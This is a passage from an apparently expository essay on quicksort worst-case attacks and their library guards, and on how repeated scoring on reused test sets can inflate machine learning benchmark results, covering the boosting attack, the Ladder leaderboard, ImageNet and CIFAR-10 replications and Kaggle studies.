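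These saved inputs are also fragile, since one extra array item can make them fail. __declspec had found that the generator worked on "int" arrays but not "long" ones, but the cause was the array's length, not its type. Another user noticed that the program that survived had stored its n numbers in an array with n + 1 places. The fix was to generate a list for n + 1 items and submit only the last n.

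Java's developers later added the guard. In *The final optimized version of Dual-Pivot Quicksort (ver.19.1)*, Yaroslavskiy (2019) presented a revision he wrote with Lea and Laurent Bourges. It uses heapsort "as a guard against quadratic time" for the larger number types. For the small types it uses counting sort, which counts how often each possible value occurs. Yaroslavskiy doesn't say in the message whether the hacks influenced this change. The revision went into Java 14 (Bateman, 2019, *Dual-pivot quicksort improvements*).

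The protection reached contestants only when they used the new version. In June 2020, AQZZ (*Java Arrays.sort() is safe now?*) was still comparing warnings about quadratic time with the more reassuring official documentation. __declspec's discussion includes a successful hack from a later contest, and one participant in the discussion was running Java 11.

### What current libraries do

Most of the widely used sorts now have a guaranteed worst case, and quicksort is still the main method in nearly all of them.

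| Library | Main method | What prevents quadratic time |
|---|---|---|
| Java 14 and later, most number types | Dual-pivot quicksort | Heapsort after 64 levels |
| C++ (GNU and LLVM) | Quicksort | Heapsort after 2 log₂ n levels |
| Go 1.19 and later | Pattern-defeating quicksort | Heapsort after about log₂ n very uneven splits |
| Rust, sort_unstable | Quicksort (ipnsort) | Heapsort after 2 log₂ n levels |
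| GNU C library (glibc) 2.39 and later | Mergesort | Mergesort itself, or heapsort if memory runs out |

Java's limit is the only one in the table that does not depend on the length of the list. The Java 15 source code on code.yawk.at sets it at 64 levels, close to Musser's limit for the longest array Java allows. It therefore allows more bad splits on shorter lists than his rule would. LLVM's C++ library adopted its guard only in 2022.

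Go's developers test their guard with McIlroy's program. An early version of the test sorted only 100 items and did not count comparisons. Levy, in *sort*, replaced it with one that sorts 10,000 items and fails if the sort makes more than about half a million comparisons. At McIlroy's rate of 0.088n², Bentley and McIlroy's sort would make 8.8 million comparisons on the same number of items.

Bergdoll and Peters (2024) designed ipnsort to replace an earlier Rust sort that also had a heapsort fallback. The older sort made some random choices but always used the same seed, to keep its behaviour reproducible. Those choices helped with unlucky patterns in ordinary data, but against someone preparing a list they were no better than a deterministic rule, and only the fallback gave protection. The new sort first checks whether the list is already in order or in reverse order. It then sets the limit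 at 2 log₂ n, rounding the logarithm down as Musser did (*core/slice/sort/unstable/mod.rs*), and switches to heapsort when the limit reaches zero (*core/slice/sort/unstable/quicksort.rs*).

glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, tried introsort and went back. Its qsort had long used mergesort when there was enough memory and quicksort otherwise, as research!rsc noted in 2008. In October 2023 Zanella (2023), in *stdlib*, turned it into an introsort. The new guard had a hole, because its depth counter did not go down when one side of a split had only a few items. McIlroy's program makes one side tiny at every level, so the counter would never have reached zero. Three weeks later Weimer (2023), in *stdlib*, closed the hole to prevent denial-of-service attacks and added a test based on McIlroy's paper.

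The GNU C Library used introsort until January 2024. Mergesort keeps tied items in their original order, and many programs had come to depend on this even though the C standard does not require it. Zanella (2024), in *stdlib*, restored mergesort for that reason and added that introsort had not been faster. The release notes, quoted by anton (2024) in *GNU C Library 2.39 released*, mention "deep application dependencies on undocumented behaviour".

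The old quicksort fallback did not return. The security company Qualys (2024) confirmed that heapsort had replaced it, though Qualys had not reviewed the new code. Red Hat's *glibc* notes describe the same change for version 9.7 of its Linux system. Zanella also deleted Weimer's test because the new qsort no longer contained a quicksort for McIlroy's program to attack.

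## The case that a reused test set is exposed in the same way

Repeated scoring on a test set has the same parts as McIlroy's attack, though they are arranged differently.

| | McIlroy's attack | Repeated scoring on a test set |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The sorting code | The test items and their answers |
| Who adapts | The comparison function, which chooses the values | The optimiser, who chooses the next submission |
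| Who asks the questions | The sort | The optimiser |
| What each reply reveals | Which of two items is smaller | What share of the submitted answers is right |
| What the damage is | Quadratic running time | A measured score above the true score |

McIlroy's program responds to the sort's queries and has no hidden values to discover. With a test set, the optimiser makes the queries. The answers are fixed from the start, and the optimiser has to work them out from the scores its submissions receive.

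The optimiser corresponds to the guesser in the guessing game. Anna's number is fixed in advance, but her opponent still learns something about it from each "higher" or "lower", just as the optimiser learns something about the hidden answers from a leaderboard score. The case against reusing test sets depends on how quickly these small pieces of information add up.

### If nobody uses the scores

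Suppose that someone chooses k models before seeing any scores, and let n now stand for the number of test items. A model earns 1 for each item it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and its measured score is the average of these n numbers. If the items are independent random draws from the source, each number has the true score as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays far from its expected value:

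Pr(measured and true scores differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For k models this gives

Pr(at least one model is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)),

an error of order √(log k / n). With 4,000 test items and δ at 5 percent, this is 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.5 for 500 models and 4.7 for a million. Scoring many models therefore does little harm if nobody uses the scores to design the next one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, also proved that no method of estimating scores can improve on this order of error in the worst case, even when all the models are fixed in advance.

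### Where the argument breaks

Now suppose that each model may depend on the scores of earlier ones. The union bound still holds, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the models that people submit, because it requires each model to be independent of the test items. A model designed using earlier scores depends on those items, so its chance of being right on one of them may be higher than its true score.

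A cruder count recovers part of the guarantee. If the optimiser follows a fixed routine, the scores so far determine the next submission. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so across all possible sequences of scores, k submissions can involve at most (n + 1)ᵏ different models. That collection is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality does apply to each model in it. Blum and Hardt use this kind of count in one of their proofs.

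The formula then has (n + 1)ᵏ in place of k. Its logarithm is k log(n + 1), so the error is of order √(k log n / n). For 500 submissions on 4,000 items, the formula guarantees only that the measured scores are within 72 points of the true ones, which is too wide a margin to be useful.

Scores can be accurate even when the guarantee about them is useless. To show that they actually go wrong, one must describe an optimiser that can make them wrong.

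### A high score from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt described one, and called its method the boosting attack. It works on a test with hidden yes/no answers:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least half.
3. For each item, take the answer given by the majority of the kept lists, and submit the result.

Suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels and the optimiser submits 500 random lists. A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √4,000/2, or about 32, so it scores 50 percent, give or take 0.8 percentage points. About 250 of the lists score at least 50 percent, and their average score is 50.63 percent.

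The edge is tiny, but all 250 lists were selected for it. On any one item, an average of 126.6 lists have the right answer, with a standard deviation of √250/2, or about 7.9. The majority is right when more than 125 lists are right, and that threshold is 0.2 standard deviations below the average. Under the normal approximation, the combined list therefore has a measured score of about 58 percent.

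Its true score is 50 percent, because the optimiser chose answers by tossing coins, without using the questions. It could only answer a new item by tossing another coin.

When k is small compared with n, the same calculation gives a measured score of about ½ + 0.23√(k/n). The table compares the vote with picking the random list that scored best, again on 4,000 labels.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True score of either |
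|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The best single list's score barely improves as the number of submissions grows, because the optimiser chose all the lists in advance and the √(log k / n) bound applies to them. The vote uses the same lists and scores. Only the vote, submitted last, depends on earlier results, and that is enough to raise its measured score far above the bound for models chosen in advance.

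Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability 2/3, the vote beats one half by at least a constant times √(k/n). This matches the crude guarantee apart from the factor of log n, so that guarantee was not overly pessimistic. Their proof holds even if the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so rounding scores to a whole percent would not stop the attack. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, was rounding to five decimal places.

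They also simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000 counted. Averaged over five runs, the combined list's leaderboard score was heavily inflated, and the inflation grew quickly with the number of submissions. Its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

The attack is more efficient if lists that score below half are reversed instead of discarded, because reversing all the answers in such a list gives one that scores above half. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, did this with 1,000 labels. The measured score rose from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79 percent that the normal approximation gives.

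Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, also weighted each list according to its score. They proved that, with random lists, no attack that works out each item's answer separately does better on average. For 500 lists and 4,000 labels, I get about 61 percent with Zheng's version and 64 percent with theirs.

These attacks work even though the voting optimiser never reads the questions, just as McIlroy's program works without reading the sorting code.

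### Recovering the answers

An optimiser with more submissions can recover the hidden answers. It submits any list of answers, then changes one and submits again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. On 4,000 yes/no labels, 4,001 submissions are enough for a perfect score.

Hiding the scores does not prevent this if the leaderboard still ranks everyone exactly. Zheng described an attacker with two accounts. The attacker uses the lower-ranked account to submit the other account's answers with one changed, trying different changes until it moves ahead. The attacker then swaps the accounts' roles and repeats the process until one account has every answer right.

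Changing one answer at a time is a slow way to recover the answers. A score on 4,000 items has 4,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 12 bits of information, and no method can be sure of recovering 4,000 yes/no answers in fewer than 335 submissions. The problem resembles the board game Mastermind, played with only the pegs that report how many positions are correct. Feldman and colleagues trace the yes/no version to Shapiro in 1960. In 1963, Erdős and Rényi showed that the best strategy for n items needs a number of submissions proportional to n / log n, and Bshouty later found an efficient procedure that achieves this.

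With few submissions, voting raises the score more than changing answers one at a time. After 500 submissions, the one-at-a-time method has determined about 500 answers, half of which were probably right already, so the measured score is only about 56 percent. Voting also works better when scores are rounded, because rounding to a whole percent usually hides the effect of one changed answer.

These attacks would not win a Kaggle prize on their own, because Kaggle ranks the final entries on a separate set of labels. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) suggests two other motives. An inflated score may discourage rivals from entering, and the attacker can use the recovered labels as extra training data for a real entry. Many research benchmarks have no second set of labels, so people quote the inflated score.

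### A limit on more careful scoring

Organisers could, for instance, add random noise to the scores they report. Feldman and colleagues note that this can reduce the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. Exact scores can become meaningless once the number of submissions approaches n, whereas noisy scores remain meaningful until it approaches n².

Probably no practical method can go much beyond n². *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) studied an analyst who asks about averages over a population, choosing each question after seeing earlier answers. Whoever answers has only n random data points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) summarises the result as showing that no efficient method can stay even mildly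 accurate over more than about n² such questions, or 16 million for a test of 4,000 items.

The result assumes that the method must run in a reasonable time, that certain computing problems are as hard as researchers generally assume, and that every question must get an accurate answer. Blum and Hardt point out that without the time limit, a method exists whose error grows only with a power of log k. Their Ladder method avoids the third condition because it guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far.

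Few leaderboards receive close to n² submissions, so this limit matters less in practice than the boosting attack, which works with a few hundred. But the limit does mean that no method of reporting scores can keep every submission's score reliable forever.

### Tests with more than two possible answers

All the figures so far are for yes/no labels, which are the easiest to exploit because learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one. If an item has 1,000 possible answers, learning that one is wrong still leaves 999.

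Feldman and colleagues worked out how much this helps. Let m be the number of possible answers, and suppose the attacker starts with no idea which is right, so that guessing scores 1/m. They proved that k submissions cannot raise the measured score above 1/m by more than about √(k log n / (nm)), provided k is well below n/m. An attacker therefore needs at least about m times as many submissions as on a yes/no test to gain the same amount. They found this surprising because naming one of m answers takes only log₂ m bits, or about ten bits for 1,000 answers.

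Their voting attack gains on the order of √(k/n)/m, which is less than the upper bound allows. They asked others to close the gap. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) took up the problem, treating the answers as a hidden sequence to reconstruct from counts of matching positions.

Offering four answers per question instead of two, as MMLU does, gives a test only modest protection. The normal approximation suggests that a weighted vote of 500 random answer lists would raise the measured score from 25 to about 31 percent on a four-choice test with 14,042 questions, and from 50 to about 57 percent on a yes/no test of the same length.

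Real attackers also start with some knowledge. Feldman and colleagues tested such an attack on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels. They gave the attacker the predictions of an ordinary model that was right about 75 percent of the time. The attack worked best when it chose only among the few labels the model rated most likely for each image. Using only the top two makes the problem almost a yes/no test. Their best attack raised the measured score by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 submissions.

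Three points is a modest gain for so many submissions, and they suggest this helps explain why ImageNet has stayed useful for so long. They also doubt that a well-meaning researcher would carry out such an elaborate attack by accident. But a gain of that size can still change the order of a leaderboard if the leading models are close together, and a stronger starting model leaves the attacker fewer plausible answers to choose between.

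### Inflated scores from ordinary methods

Some common ways of improving a model use leaderboard scores much as the boosting attack does, although nobody trying to build a good model submits coin tosses. Feldman and colleagues note that their weighted vote is close to standard methods for combining models. A team that averages its highest-scoring submissions is doing something similar, whatever its intentions.

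Choosing a model's inputs by leaderboard score can have the same effect. Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested this on data from an Alzheimer's disease competition, in which entrants predicted people's scores on a mental-state examination from brain-scan measurements. They used 300 randomly chosen measurements from 628 people, whom they split into three roughly equal groups for training, the public leaderboard and final scoring. They then shuffled the examination scores within each group, so that no measurement had any real connection with the scores and any apparent success on the leaderboard was due to chance.

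They built and submitted 300 small models, each using one measurement. They then trained a single model on up to 30 of the measurements that had scored best on the leaderboard. Across 1,000 shuffles, adding more of these measurements raised the model's public leaderboard score but lowered its final score, so an entrant who trusted the leaderboard would have kept adding them.

The conditions favoured overfitting, because the leaderboard group had only about 210 people and was used to score 300 submissions. But medical competitions often have to use groups this small, and their organisers usually can't add more patients.

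### Cases on real leaderboards

The clearest recent evidence from working leaderboards is of developers using the test data while tuning their models, which is simpler than a voting attack. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examines the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of drug-research benchmarks. Its 22 "ADMET" leaderboards rank models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. Anyone can download the test sets with their answers.

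The team built models for all 22 leaderboards in two ways. It chose the inputs and settings for one set using the training data, and deliberately overfitted the other set by choosing them using the test data. The first set reached the top three on 2 leaderboards, while the overfitted set did so on 10, including 5 first places. On the leaderboard for how quickly liver preparations clear a drug, overfitting moved the model from 14th to 1st. On the one for bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, the model stayed 21st.

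This shows how much a developer can gain by tuning on a public test set, but not how many scores they would need to gain as much if the answers were hidden. Both counts use the best rank among three versions of each model, so even the honest models benefited slightly from selection on the test set. The audit also comes from Receptor.AI, which develops its own models of this kind.

Koleiev and colleagues also found two real entries, both by one developer, whose tuning had used test molecules. An incorrect function call had reshuffled the whole data set before tuning. With the error corrected, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. But Koleiev and colleagues do not think that test-set tuning explains most of the leading results. A model called MapLight, which used the same set of inputs for every task, ranked in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards,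 more often than their own overfitted models did.

Blum and Hardt cite common complaints about overfitting to Kaggle's public leaderboard as a motive for their work. The one competition they examined in detail gave little support to these complaints. It had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and the top 50 generally scored slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones. Chance could explain the difference.

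Tuning on the data used for the final score is also common outside competitions. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list well-known examples, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa. To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of five data sets. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and picked the one that scored best on either separate validation data or the test set.

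Selecting on the test set raised the average measured score in all 40 cases, by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. When only one design had this advantage, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. When every design had it, the rankings stayed the same on three of the five data sets, and one pair of adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two.

Their optimiser was weak, as they acknowledge. It drew all 30 combinations without looking at any scores and then took the best, which is like submitting the single best list of coin tosses instead of the vote. The √(log k / n) bound covers that kind of selection, so the theory predicts a small effect. They expect that methods that use earlier results to choose the next settings could produce larger gaps.

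## The case that ordinary reuse does little harm

Researchers who defend the reuse of test sets, including Moritz Hardt, who helped devise the boosting attack, accept the attack's mathematics. They argue that someone trying to build a good image classifier isn't trying to produce a worst case, and that the models ordinary developers keep seem to be better on fresh data too. Lea defended Java's unguarded sort in much the same way when he wrote that bad patterns practically never occur. That defence held until contestants had a reason to supply such patterns, so the case for benchmarks also depends on who is using them and why.

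### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it. By the late 2010s, developers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often tuning on the same images they reported scores on. If ordinary reuse makes a test set unreliable, it should have made these two unreliable.

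In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after a first attempt on CIFAR-10 alone in 2018. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 unused images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two team members labelled them. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then selected those that showed the right object, and the team kept 10,000.

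Every published model tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress.

| Test set | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15, a widely used network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
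| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a widely used network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Falls like these look like adaptive overfitting, but they have three possible sources. Recht and colleagues wrote the fall as a sum:

old score − new score = (old score − true score) + (true score − true score on the new source) + (true score on the new source − new score).

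The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test images. The second is the effect of any difference between the old and new sources, and the third is chance in drawing the new images. Chance matters little here, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues compared many models, because one model's scores are not enough to separate the first two brackets. The later, higher-scoring models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more on the new images than the early models did, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The order of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell mainly because of a shift in the data that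 made the new images slightly harder.

They tested this on ImageNet by choosing images from the same Flickr pool in three ways. The share of workers who picked an image as showing the right object is a rough measure of how easy the image is. Models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the old test on the set that best matched the old images by this measure. The drop was only 3.2 points on images that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test on the most-picked images. All three sets had correct labels. The choice of images therefore moved scores by about 14 points, roughly the whole range between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its closest relatives.

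This was puzzling because the largest fall came on the set that was supposed to match. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that fall to noise in the workers' choices. Only about ten workers had judged each image, and the Flickr pool contained many hard images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A Flickr image that most of its ten workers picked was therefore more likely to be a hard image that had scored well by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share who picked it was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Recht's team had selected images on a noisy measurement and then trusted that measurement, which is in effect the same mistake an incautious developer makes with models.

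After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points of an 11.7-point fall to the choice of images. The other 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences in the images, or both.

Comparing many models cannot settle that remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing their ranking. Harder images can also make weak models lose more than strong ones, which could hide a small amount of overfitting among the strong ones. They wrote that ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from exactly the same source as the first.

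### What 120 competitions showed

Kaggle competitions have such a second test set, the private items that decide the final ranking. Contestants see no private scores until the competition ends. If the organisers split the items into public and private sets at random, the private items are fresh data, and the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made this comparison for 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). The team included Hardt and several people who had worked on the new ImageNet test set, including Recht.

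The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Adaptive overfitting would have raised public scores relative to private ones.

The best submissions might have overfitted more than the rest, so the team also examined the top 10 percent by public score in each competition. In the four largest competitions, the largest overstatement was about one point, in a contest to predict insurance purchases. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, the top public scores were about one point too low. Even if contestants had fixed every submission in advance, the √(log k / n) bound would have allowed errors of up to 4.7 points there, and the cruder bound for adaptive submissions gives no guarantee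 at that size.

A more sensitive test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Unusually large gaps were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts, as we would expect from adaptive overfitting. But with a test set of nearly 200,000 items, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. The calculation also did not account for the similarity between many of the submissions.

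Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps. One of them did not divide public and private items randomly. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 items, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. They suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum test set size. Setting aside the competition with the non-random division is fair, but excluding those with small test sets is more of a problem for the general claim, because the theory predicts the most trouble when test sets are small.

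The other 86 competitions used different scoring rules and showed broadly similar results, though Kaggle's records were not detailed enough to calculate margins of error for them.

Kaggle contestants also have a good reason not to overfit, since they are likely to lose the prize if they raise their public score at the expense of accuracy on the hidden data used for the final ranking. Researchers who publish a score on a public benchmark are often not tested again on hidden data.

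### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues deliberately tuned models on test data, whereas both of these studies looked back at what people had already done. In each run, they drew a training set at random from all the labelled items, allowing repeats, and split the items never drawn into a validation half and a test half. For each half, they picked whichever of their 30 models did best on it, then compared the two chosen models on the test half. They did 30 runs for each of the eight designs on each of the five data sets.

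Both picks come from the same 30 models, so any difference is due to the data used to choose them. The test-tuned pick is the best of the 30 on that half, so it can never score lower there than the other pick. The inflation is its average lead.

| Data set | Task | Items in test half | Inflation, in points | Run-to-run spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
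| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC | Spot paraphrases | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| MNIST-1D | Classify simple artificial signals | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

The ranges cover the eight designs. The run-to-run spread is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's score over the 30 runs, each with new data splits, settings and seeds. The inflation was smaller than this spread in 35 of the 40 combinations of design and data set. The exceptions were four designs on MRPC and one on RTE, where the inflation reached 1.25 times the spread.

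This comparison slightly understates the harm from test-tuning. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, which raises scores as often as it lowers them, but it doesn't remove the effect of test-tuning, which always raises them. A one-point gain from test-tuning can therefore mislead readers even if two runs without it often differ by more.

The rankings were more stable than the scores. The best design stayed first on all five data sets when every design had the same advantage. The two pairs that swapped places, on MRPC and CoLA, had been 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, far less than the run-to-run spread.

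The effect was small even though there was room for much more overfitting. Models trained directly on the test half scored between 98.9 and 100 percent on it. Choosing among 30 models that were not trained on it produced less than a tenth of that possible gain, partly because the same model often scored best on both halves. On CIFAR-10, this happened in nearly half of the runs.

The study also helps with the question that Recht and colleagues left open. Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 models they had picked on Recht's new images. The small advantage from test-tuning vanished, with the validation-tuned models averaging 86.16 percent and the test-tuned ones 86.12 percent. Both groups scored far below their earlier results; the validation-tuned models had averaged 93.9 percent on their own test halves. For models at that level, the line that Recht's team fitted to published models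 predicts 85.9 percent, close to what both groups scored.

These test halves were random draws from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about one in six of which came from the official test set. If developers had fitted their designs to the official test images, most of the resulting inflation should have disappeared on the reshuffled halves. But the VGG-15 network scored 93.6 percent on those halves, compared with 93.0 percent on the official test set in Recht's study. On the new images, it scored about 85 percent in both studies. This is strong evidence that most of the fall on CIFAR-10 happened because the new images were harder.

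### Rankings as the product

In these studies, the models' absolute scores changed a great deal, but their order mostly stayed the same. Hardt bases his defence of benchmarks on this contrast. In the essay, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. Researchers usually justify a new method by showing that it beats the previous best on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), using Hardt's phrase, calls this practice the "iron rule" of the field. Researchers need to know which method is better, and they can often find out without knowing exactly how good either one is.

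Simple arithmetic shows when this works. For two models A and B,

measured lead of A = true lead of A + (inflation of A − inflation of B).

If reuse inflates two models' scores equally, their order stays the same. The order changes only if the difference in inflation is larger than the better model's true lead. Fregonara's rankings of designs tuned on the test set were stable because every design got a similar boost, and they changed much more often when only one design got it. Unequal inflation also explains how Koleiev's overfitted models climbed the drug-research leaderboards, where they competed with models that other people had tuned differently.

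Hardt's evidence goes beyond replicas of old test sets. Popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, though the images are very different. His group also built a data set called ImageNot, which Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes as differing from ImageNet in everything but its size and number of classes. People had carefully checked ImageNet's images, whereas the group chose ImageNot's from a noisy collection of web pages using only the captions' text. When the group trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

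A design that was tuned only to the quirks of ImageNet's test images would have had no advantage on ImageNot, so this result is good evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real. But each design was retrained from scratch on the new data, so the experiment does not show that a particular trained model will keep its score, or even its rank, on other data.

Many people also need the score itself. A hospital choosing software to read scans has to know how often the software will be wrong, as well as whether it beats its competitors. Hardt concedes in his essay that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons between people and machines, and he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

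### Conditions the studies did not cover

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. If a model's true score is 80 percent, the typical sampling error is 0.4 points on 10,000 items and 2.8 points on 209, so picking the top score favors luck much more on the smaller test. Consistent with this, Fregonara found the least inflation on the largest test half and the most on the smallest. The Alzheimer's leaderboard in Chaibub Neto's experiment used about 210 people, well below the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues recommend.

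The scoring rule matters too. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied cases where tuning overfits the validation data and so picks worse settings. They found that this tended to do more harm when people tuned for accuracy than for log loss, which also accounts for how confident the model was in each answer.

Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D design with 100 combinations of settings instead of 30, and with 10,000 test items. The inflation was still small compared with the run-to-run spread. In theory, inflation grows slowly with the size of a random search. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of 30,000 scores is on average about four standard errors too high, only twice as much as the highest of 30. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a program makes thousands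 of attempts and learns from each one.

None of the three studies set out to observe a deliberate attacker. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. The attacks often produced a model that ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the attacker. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem, so their result is compatible with the Kaggle findings.

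In the ImageNet era, competitors generally trained on the same images, so a difference in test scores was evidence about their methods. Language models are trained on different and often undisclosed collections of web text, and some may have seen material much closer to the test than others. Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher simply because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

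Hardt sees another weakness in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, as language-model benchmarks now commonly do. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. On popular benchmarks of this kind, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders' answers stay the same. He therefore does not extend the finding that ImageNet rankings are stable to these benchmarks.

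## What has kept reuse safe, and when it stops working

The boosting attack turns random guesses into a high score within a few hundred submissions, yet years of tuning on ImageNet and in Kaggle competitions seem to have inflated scores only slightly. Most explanations hold that ordinary developers act on much less of the information in each score than an attacker would. If that is right, reuse is safe only while developers continue to work this way. That could change because leaderboards now report many scores for each model and programs now do much of the tuning.

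### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that deliberately reveals little. It stores the best score reported so far and uses a margin η that the organiser sets in advance. For each submission, it does the following:

1. Measure the score on the test set.
2. If the score beats the stored best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it and store it as the new best.
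3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score is 80 percent. Submissions that score 79, 81 and 81.9 percent all get the reply 80. One that scores 82.6 gets 82. From the first three replies, the optimiser learns only that none of those models was a clear improvement.

The Ladder greatly reduces the number of models an optimiser could end up with. With exact scores on n items, k submissions allow up to (n + 1)ᵏ different models. On the Ladder, the reported score can rise only about 1/η times, because each rise is at least η and no score exceeds 100 percent. A complete record of the replies therefore lists only the submissions at which the score rose and the new score each time. Each entry takes about log₂ k bits for the submission's position and log₂(1/η) bits for the score, or about (1/η) log₂(k/η) bits in total for all entries.

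An optimiser with a fixed routine can therefore reach at most about (k/η)^(1/η) models. As before, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to that fixed collection, and they give a sampling error of order

√(log(k/η) / (ηn)).

The Ladder adds an error of up to about η, because it hides improvements smaller than the margin. Lowering η reduces this second error but increases the first. The two balance when η³ is about log(kn)/n, for a total error of order

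(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With the constants from the proof and the best choice of η, the Ladder's guarantee for 500 submissions on 4,000 items is about 22 percentage points, compared with 72 for exact scores. That is still too wide to rank models. A million submissions would widen it only to about 26 points.

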